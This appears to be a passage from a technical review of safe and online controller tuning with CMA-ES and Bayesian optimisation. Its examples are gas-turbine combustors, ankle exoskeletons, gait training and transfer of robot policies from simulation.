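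The algorithm estimates L itself by fitting a Gaussian process to the trials from the last five generations and finding the steepest slope of the fit. It raises the estimate when it has little data and after every generation that contains a violation.

Uchida and colleagues tested it on four standard functions with 5 and 20 parameters, using ten safe seeds and 50 runs each. In one set of tests, half of the search space was unsafe. With 5 parameters, more than three quarters of the runs had no unsafe evaluation. With 20 parameters, the algorithm made unsafe evaluations in the first iterations on two of the functions, probably because the model had too little data to estimate L.

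In another set of tests, the optimum lay exactly on the safety boundary. The safe version's median number of unsafe evaluations was zero on every function, while ordinary CMA-ES and the other baselines kept making unsafe evaluations. The safe version was slower, needing nearly twice as many evaluations on the slowest function.

These tests had no noise, and Uchida and colleagues leave realistic problems to future work. They also assume that a Lipschitz constant L exists, which rules out a safety measure that jumps. Fiedler and colleagues raise the more basic objection that estimating L during the search requires trials that already have to be safe. The violations in twenty dimensions occurred at this stage. Safe CMA-ES therefore suits systems where a few failures are tolerable.

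*Adaptive Stochastic Natural Gradient Method for Safe Optimization on Binary Space* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to on/off choices, such as which drugs to combine. It replaces CMA-ES with a method for binary variables and measures distance by the number of variables that differ. Like its predecessor, the new method reduced unsafe evaluations on test functions and assumes measurements without noise.

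### A wrong slope or a wrong start

In the tank example, the safe range of 0.7 to 1.3 depends on L = 10. If the overshoot can actually rise by 20 °C per unit of gain, it could reach 8 °C at a gain of 1.3, above the limit of 5 °C. The data may not reveal this, because the overshoot can be nearly flat around the gains already tried and rise steeply just beyond them.

An unsafe seed is worse, because the first trial may fail. LoSBO's proof infers the safety of each new controller from the safety of an earlier one, starting with the seed. Gains that were safe in simulation may be unsafe on the machine, and gains that were safe when few people drew hot water may scald someone when demand changes. An engineer therefore has to test the seed under the worst conditions expected during tuning.

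### The case for exploring widely

Caution can also leave a search stuck with a mediocre controller. Suppose the loop with the limit of 1.6 becomes stable again above a gain of 2.0 and performs much better there. From a mean of 1.0, a spread of 0.3 produces a gain above 2.0 about once in 2,300 samples, and a spread of 0.6 about once in 21. But the wider spread also puts 11% of samples in the unstable gap between 1.6 and 2.0, compared with 2.2% for the narrower one. SafeOpt would normally never cross that gap, because it can extend its safe set only through safe gains.

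Whether 11% is too much depends on the damage. Fiedler and colleagues note that a robot's crash may be only a failed experiment. They don't recommend SafeOpt for such cases, because a few crashes are acceptable and bolder exploration can lead to a better controller. In Fröhlich and colleagues' basketball task, low exploration did not always give good average performance, because a search could get stuck in a local optimum. PPO had the same problem with the traffic formula.

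Wide sampling does not guarantee escape from a local optimum. Curcio and colleagues point out that evolution strategies can get trapped in one if they combine candidates badly. Small steps can also lead out of a local optimum. In a two-parameter illustration, CRBO found a local optimum, explored its surroundings and reached the global one in small steps, which it could do because it keeps a record of the points it has visited. But if a band of dangerous gains lies between the two optima, small steps take the search through it.

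### Why small steps are not enough

Policy-gradient methods can also make a live system unstable, even though each update changes the parameters only slightly. If the cost falls steadily as the gain rises towards the stability limit of 1.6, a method that raises the gain by 0.01 per update will go from 1.0 to that limit in 60 updates. PPO's cap on policy changes doesn't remove the danger, because even a small change in the actions can make a system unstable if it is already near its limit. The random actions that these methods learn from are also risky. Schoellig and colleagues' overview of learning methods for control lists no built-in guarantee of stability or safety for model-free reinforcement learning.

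A search that takes small steps may give an engineer who watches the response time to stop, because a loop's oscillations usually take longer to die out as it approaches instability. CMA-ES can jump from a calm response to an unstable one between consecutive trials. But if the danger begins abruptly, as when a foot catches on a step, a gradual search gives no warning either. Protection then has to come from outside the search, for example from a supervisor that switches to a backup controller when the system leaves its safe range. Such a supervisor can also protect a system that CMA-ES is tuning.

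## When has CMA-ES been used on running systems, and what made it possible?

Two experiments are the best evidence that CMA-ES can be used online. In one, it tuned the controller of a gas-turbine combustor while the flame was burning, and in the other, it tuned an exoskeleton while a person walked in it. Each search took less than an hour and a half.

### A combustor that pulsates

In a gas-turbine combustor, a pressure wave can disturb the flame, which then releases heat unevenly and strengthens the wave. This feedback, called a thermoacoustic instability, is loud and can damage the combustor. In *A Method for Handling Uncertainty in Evolutionary Optimization*, Hansen, Niederberger and colleagues (2009) tried to suppress it on a laboratory rig with controllers that used pressure measurements to control secondary fuel injectors. Extra fuel injected at the right moment releases heat that counteracts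 the wave.

The simpler of their two controllers used a gain K and a delay τ. In essence, its command was

u(t) = K · p(t − τ),

where p is the measured pressure. A delay that is wrong by half a period makes the extra fuel drive the wave instead of damping it. The other controller came from a model of the combustor and a design method called H∞, which limits how strongly a system can amplify disturbances in the worst case. CMA-ES tuned two or three parameters, depending on the controller. Engineers usually set such parameters by trial and error.

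The objective was to minimize the sound level in the combustor. Each evaluation lasted between 1 and 10 seconds, and a run made about 395 evaluations in 4,800 seconds, or one every 12 seconds. On average, at least 2 of those 12 seconds were therefore spent on something other than measuring, such as switching controllers.

Without control, the level was 148.72 dB. The two tuned controllers lowered it to 146.67 and 146.16 dB. Decibels are logarithmic, so these small reductions correspond to pressure waves with about 21% and 26% less amplitude.

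These figures compare a tuned controller with no controller, so they don't show how CMA-ES compares with careful manual tuning. With two parameters, 395 evaluations would also have nearly covered a 20-by-20 grid, but a grid search finds the best setting for only one operating condition, which on this rig meant one air/fuel ratio. When the ratio changed during a run, CMA-ES moved to new parameters without a restart.

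The search was also long enough for CMA-ES to adapt its covariance matrix C to the shape of the cost function. The default time constant of C is 25 evaluations for two parameters and about 42 for three, so 395 evaluations span at least nine time constants.

### Repeating trials to check the ranking

A flame is turbulent, so one second of sound gives a noisy estimate of the sound level. Longer evaluations are more reliable, but they waste time early in a search, when the candidates differ widely. In Hansen and colleagues' work, the program adjusted the length automatically by checking how stable its ranking of the candidates was.

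After evaluating a generation, the program runs a few of the candidates a second time. It then counts how many places each repeated candidate has moved in the ranking. If the second-best of six comes back second or third, noise is doing little harm. If it comes back fifth, the ranking may be close to random. The program compares the moves with a threshold based on what a random order would produce, and calls the excess s. Write t for the length of an evaluation and t_max for its upper limit. The rule is then

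t ← a · t if s > 0 and t is below t_max,

σ ← b · σ if s > 0 and t has reached t_max,

t ← t / a if s ≤ 0,

with a and b both greater than 1. With a = 1.5, for example, six noisy generations in a row would take the evaluation from one second to its limit of ten.

Widening the cloud makes the differences between candidates stand out from the noise, and it stops the search from converging on a candidate that scored well by luck. It also helps when the system drifts, because a cloud that had shrunk to a point would take a long time to follow a moving optimum. However, the combustor keeps running at settings some way from the best one for as long as the search continues.

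The method uses only changes of rank, so it works with any noise distribution, and it needs few extra evaluations. However, the system must be able to return to an earlier setting quickly. A combustor can do this because it responds within seconds, but a person's breathing takes longer to respond.

### An exoskeleton tuned by breath

An ankle exoskeleton pulls on the heel as the foot pushes off, which reduces the work the calf muscles do. The reduction depends on the size and timing of the pull, and the best pattern varies from person to person. Simulation is of limited help because nobody can accurately predict how a person will respond.

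Zhang, Fiers and colleagues (2017), in *Human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, therefore tuned the pattern while the participant walked. "Human-in-the-loop optimization" is now the name of the field. The four parameters were the peak torque, the time of the peak, and the rise and fall times around it. Each setting of the four, which they called a control law, ran for two minutes while they calculated the participant's energy use from breath measurements taken through a mask. The body takes several minutes to settle after a change in assistance, so they estimated the final energy use from those two minutes.

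Each generation tested eight control laws, the default for four parameters, and took 16 minutes. The whole search took 64 minutes and covered four generations, or 32 control laws. By the default formulas, the updates had replaced only about 40% of the starting covariance matrix by then, so most of the benefit probably came from moving the mean.

The tuned patterns reduced the energy used in walking by an average of 24.2% compared with wearing the device at zero torque, and by 5.8% compared with using one fixed pattern for everybody. These percentages suggest that the fixed pattern alone saved nearly 20%, or about four fifths of the total reduction. The zero-torque baseline also makes the savings look larger, because the wearer carries the device's weight without getting any help from it. For two of the eleven participants, the search needed a reset and more walking.

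### Why a changing person favours CMA-ES

Zhang and colleagues preferred CMA-ES partly because people adapt to the exoskeleton while the search is running. Beginners resist it at first and then learn to use its help, so they use less energy in the second hour than in the first under the same control law. CMA-ES compares a candidate only with the others in its generation and then discards the scores. If energy use falls by 3% for every candidate between two generations, the ranking within each generation stays the same.

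Bayesian optimisation usually fits one model to all the trials. If the walker has improved between trials, the model attributes the improvement to whichever settings were tried last. *Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025) makes this point too, but adds that a Bayesian method can be built to allow for noise and changes over time. It can, for instance, give old trials less weight, but fatigue, concentration and learning are hard to model.

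CMA-ES offers only partial protection, because a generation of eight two-minute trials takes about 16 minutes, and a person can learn or tire in that time. Later candidates may then rank higher or lower because the person has changed, not because the candidates are better or worse. Since candidates are drawn at random, this shouldn't push the search steadily in one direction, but it does add noise.

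### The rival result

Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017) argued for Bayesian optimisation in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters* because breath measurements are slow and noisy. In *Human-in-the-loop optimization of hip assistance with a soft exosuit during walking*, Ding, Kim and colleagues (2018) then applied it to a garment that pulls on the hip through cables. Tuning two timing parameters took about 21 minutes on average, and energy use fell by 17.4% compared with walking without the suit.

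That is a third of the time Zhang and colleagues needed, but the exosuit study tuned half as many parameters, assisted a different joint and used a stricter baseline. Neither experiment ran both methods on the same people. Walsh, one of the exosuit researchers, and colleagues later used CMA-ES too. *Wearable Robots for the Community* describes how they used it to tune three parameters of hip assistance in eight people. The resulting profile saved more energy on average than commonly used ones.

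A direct comparison exists only in simulation. In *Improving CMA-ES convergence speed, efficiency, and reliability in noisy robot optimization problems*, Martin and Collins (2026) built an artificial cost function from the 2017 ankle data and added three standard test functions. They gave every measurement an error whose standard deviation fell from 34.2% for half a minute of walking to 0.4% for five and a half minutes, plus a further 3% that longer walking does not reduce.

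They also changed CMA-ES. Two candidates that lie close together probably have similar costs, so ranking them correctly takes a precise measurement. Their version, AS-CMA, finds the distance d from each candidate to its nearest neighbour and allows the candidate a relative error of

ε = k d / (√2 · β · y),

where k is the estimated change in cost per unit of distance, y is the average cost, and β is the required ratio of signal to noise, 1.3 by default. The program takes k and y from the previous generation, or from the user's rough guesses in the first. From ε the program works out how long the person has to walk. With k and y both equal to 1, a candidate whose neighbour is 0.2 away can have an error of 11%, and one whose neighbour is 0.05 away only 2.7%.

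Hansen and colleagues' method remeasures candidates, but AS-CMA never does, because the walker would need several more minutes to settle after each return to an old setting. AS-CMA reached within 5% of the best cost in 393 of 400 runs, and it was 24 to 65% faster than CMA-ES with the best fixed measuring time for each function. The total cost of all its trials, which is close to the regret that matters online, was 29 to 76% lower.

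Bayesian optimisation was better still on the ankle function. At its best measuring time, it needed 71% less time than AS-CMA, and it needed half the time on a simple bowl with twenty parameters. It did worse than AS-CMA on the two harder functions. It took about six times as long on one with a curved valley, and on one with many local minima it got within 5% in only 42% of runs.

The comparison doesn't settle the matter for real walkers. Martin and Collins developed one of the competitors, and they gave the Bayesian optimiser a noise model that did not match the noise. The simulations may also have put CMA-ES at a disadvantage, because all four cost functions stayed fixed throughout a run, and the main reason for choosing CMA-ES was that people learn. Martin and Collins designed AS-CMA to rely little on old trials because a walker's cost function can shift between novice and expert.

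In a later test on one participant wearing a real ankle exoskeleton, AS-CMA reduced energy use by 42% compared with zero torque, close to the 39% expected from earlier experiments. With only one participant, the test shows little more than that the program runs as intended.

### Ranking walkers without a mask

Measuring a walker's energy use with a breathing mask takes two minutes for each controller setting. CMA-ES only needs to know how the settings rank, not their exact energy use. Slade, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2022), in *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world*, used this to replace the mask with the sensors already on the exoskeleton.

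They trained a simple statistical model, a logistic regression, to compare two control laws at a time. Its inputs were the differences between the two in ankle angle and ankle velocity over the stride, 30 values each, and in the four torque parameters. Its output was the probability p_ij that law i costs less energy than law j. The program compared every pair in a generation and gave each law the score

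S_i = Σ p_ij, summed over all other laws j.

CMA-ES then ranked the laws by S_i and updated as usual.

Testing each control law on a treadmill now took 30 seconds, so eight generations of eight laws took 32 minutes, compared with more than two hours with the mask. In nine participants, the two methods found similar parameters and produced similar savings. However, the training data came from about 3,600 two-minute trials in an earlier experiment, so the first fast search could begin only after about 120 hours of walking with the mask.

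Slade and colleagues then tested the method outdoors. Ten people walked on a public pavement for an hour, in short bouts at varying speeds, while the exoskeleton's own microcontroller ran the search. Evaluating each control law took only 44 continuous steps. Afterwards, the participants walked 9% faster than in normal shoes and used 17% less energy to cover the same distance, this time measured with a mask. These benefits were roughly twice those of a general pattern that also adapted to speed. However, the general pattern came from treadmill walking, and Slade and colleagues acknowledge that one based on outdoor walking might have done better.

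Of the cases here, this one comes closest to tuning a device during ordinary use, but it was still an experiment. Every participant already had at least eight hours of practice with powered ankle exoskeletons, and the search had not settled after an hour. Slade and colleagues describe the device as a prototype that would need substantial improvement before anyone used it daily without supervision.

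The model can also be wrong, and a search will exploit its errors just as it exploits a simulator's. Slade and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee the result is optimal. Gordon, McGreavy and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Exoskeleton Assistance Via Online Simulation of Metabolic Cost*, avoided the mask differently, by estimating energy use with a simulation that ran during the walk.

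### A search that made no difference

Christou and colleagues used CMA-ES to tune a leg exoskeleton for people relearning to walk. The device is meant to help only as much as necessary, so it leaves the leg alone while the joints stay near a reference path and pulls them back when they stray. CMA-ES chose the stiffness of this pull by minimizing a combination of the device's effort, the walker's error and a small penalty for high stiffness.

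Six healthy people who had never worn such a device took part over two days. CMA-ES adjusted the stiffness of the hip and knee on one leg. Each setting ran for a minute, and the first 15 seconds did not count. After every seven settings, the participant rested for five minutes. There were ten generations, for a total of 70 trials.

The search appeared to converge to a different pair of stiffnesses for each person. In later tests, neither the best setting found nor the final mean performed significantly better than the stiffness everyone had started with. Performance improved from the first day to the second with all the controllers, because the participants' learning outweighed any effect of the tuning.

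Six people are too few to rule out a small benefit. One of the settings tested was chosen for having the best of 70 single noisy scores, so its score probably owed something to luck. The final mean doesn't have that problem, but it did no better. Christou and colleagues suspect that a controller of this kind works about equally well over a range of stiffnesses, which would have left little for the search to find. When the samples cluster more tightly around a point, the search is settling there, but a separate test is needed to show whether that point is good.

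### Which method people use now

Bayesian optimisation and CMA-ES both remain in use. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) describes them as the field's main methods, and builds on Bayesian optimisation using the wearer's preferences instead of measured energy use. Martin and Collins report a belief that Bayesian optimisation has the advantage below about 20 parameters, which would cover nearly every search in this section. They also cite a 2021 exoskeleton study that used CMA-ES to tune 22 parameters. With that many parameters, CMA-ES tests 13 candidates per generation by default, which takes 26 minutes of walking at two minutes per candidate.

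Nine years after the first ankle experiment, *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists fast optimisation from a limited number of trials among the field's open challenges.

### What the successful cases had in common

The table sets out four of the searches that used CMA-ES on hardware. The times leave out rest and practice.

| Search | Parameters | One trial | Trials | Time |
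|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combustor (Hansen and colleagues) | 2 or 3 | 1–10 seconds | about 395 | 80 minutes |
| Ankle, with mask (Zhang and colleagues) | 4 | 2 minutes | 32 | 64 minutes |
| Ankle, with sensors (Slade and colleagues) | 4 | 30 seconds | 64 | 32 minutes |
| Gait training (Christou and colleagues) | 2 | 1 minute | 70 | 70 minutes over two days |

These searches tuned at most four parameters, in trials of at most two minutes. The first update therefore came within 16 minutes, and on the combustor after little more than a minute. At Ault and colleagues' intersection, it would have come after 24 days. Much of the usual objection to using CMA-ES online is that episodes are long, so the objection is much weaker when an episode takes ten seconds.

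Short trials also limit the damage. A bad control law makes someone walk awkwardly for two minutes, and a bad combustor setting makes an already loud rig somewhat louder for a few seconds. The walkers had also volunteered and given written consent, whereas the household with the water tank or the drivers at a junction would not have had a say in the trials.

Before the search began, the researchers also used pilot tests to find tolerable ranges of torque, timing or gain, and the program stayed within them. In the outdoor experiment, the motor could not produce more than 54 newton-metres, and the search reached that limit for several participants. Such limits exclude the worst settings that could be drawn from an unbounded normal distribution. They work well for two to four parameters because people can test the extreme combinations by hand.

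On the combustor, each new controller started at low gain, which was then raised gradually, with a stable controller to fall back on and an operator standing by. A controller with the wrong delay strengthens the pressure wave, but only weakly at a tenth of the gain, so there is time to switch controllers before the pulsation grows. This works only on systems that give some warning before they fail. It would not protect a walking robot that trips, because starting at low gain doesn't make the fall milder.

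These precautions are not specific to CMA-ES. A Bayesian optimiser or an engineer tuning by hand could use the same limits, ramp and operator. Without them, CMA-ES looks much less attractive on hardware. On the pendulum of Fröhlich and colleagues, it came close to damaging the equipment until they halved its initial step-size. The combustor and exoskeleton experiments are good evidence that people can make a system safe enough for CMA-ES to explore, but they provide little evidence about whether its way of exploring is safe.

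Working on the real system was also useful because nobody had a simulator that predicted how a given person would respond to a given torque, and because the combustor's behaviour shifted with its operating conditions.

### Leaving only a few numbers to search

A neural network with thousands of weights fails the first condition, but the search doesn't have to change the weights. Yu, Liu and Turk (2018), in *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, trained a network in simulation whose inputs were the robot's measurements and a short list μ of physical properties, such as friction and body mass. They randomized these properties for every training trial and gave the network the true values. The network therefore learned a family of policies, and changing μ switches between them. For example, the robot might move cautiously when μ describes a slippery floor but run when it describes a rough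 one.

In the new environment, the weights stay fixed and CMA-ES looks for the μ that earns the highest reward:

μ* = arg max J_target(π_μ).

The search selects the policy that works best, whether or not that policy was trained with the robot's true friction or mass. For example, it would select a policy trained for a heavy foot if that policy worked best on a robot with a light foot and slow motors. This is useful when the new environment differs in ways that the list doesn't include.

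Yu and colleagues tested the idea on a one-legged hopping robot, with 2, 5 or 10 numbers in μ. Two were too few, perhaps because the family then had too little variety. With five or ten, the robot hopped similarly well in the new environment. The rival methods, which included one policy trained to work across all environments and another trained to identify its environment, did not transfer well even after further training on the same amount of new data. Yu and colleagues also considered Bayesian optimisation and model-based methods for the search, but found that CMA-ES reliably needed the least data.

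In one set of tests, the search used 30,000 time steps in the new environment, compared with a million for a policy trained there from scratch. If a full trial lasts 1,000 steps, the search needed 30 trials, or more if some ended early because the robot fell.

All of the target environments were simulated. Yu and colleagues trained in one physics simulator and tested in another, and in some cases added delays, more realistic motors or a soft foot. These changes imitate the gap between a simulator and a real robot, but falls in simulation do no damage. On hardware, the method has some advantage because every candidate is a policy that learned to move in some simulated world, so it is less likely to do something absurd than a network with randomly altered weights. The robot can still fall, and the search can identify which values of μ to avoid only by trying them.
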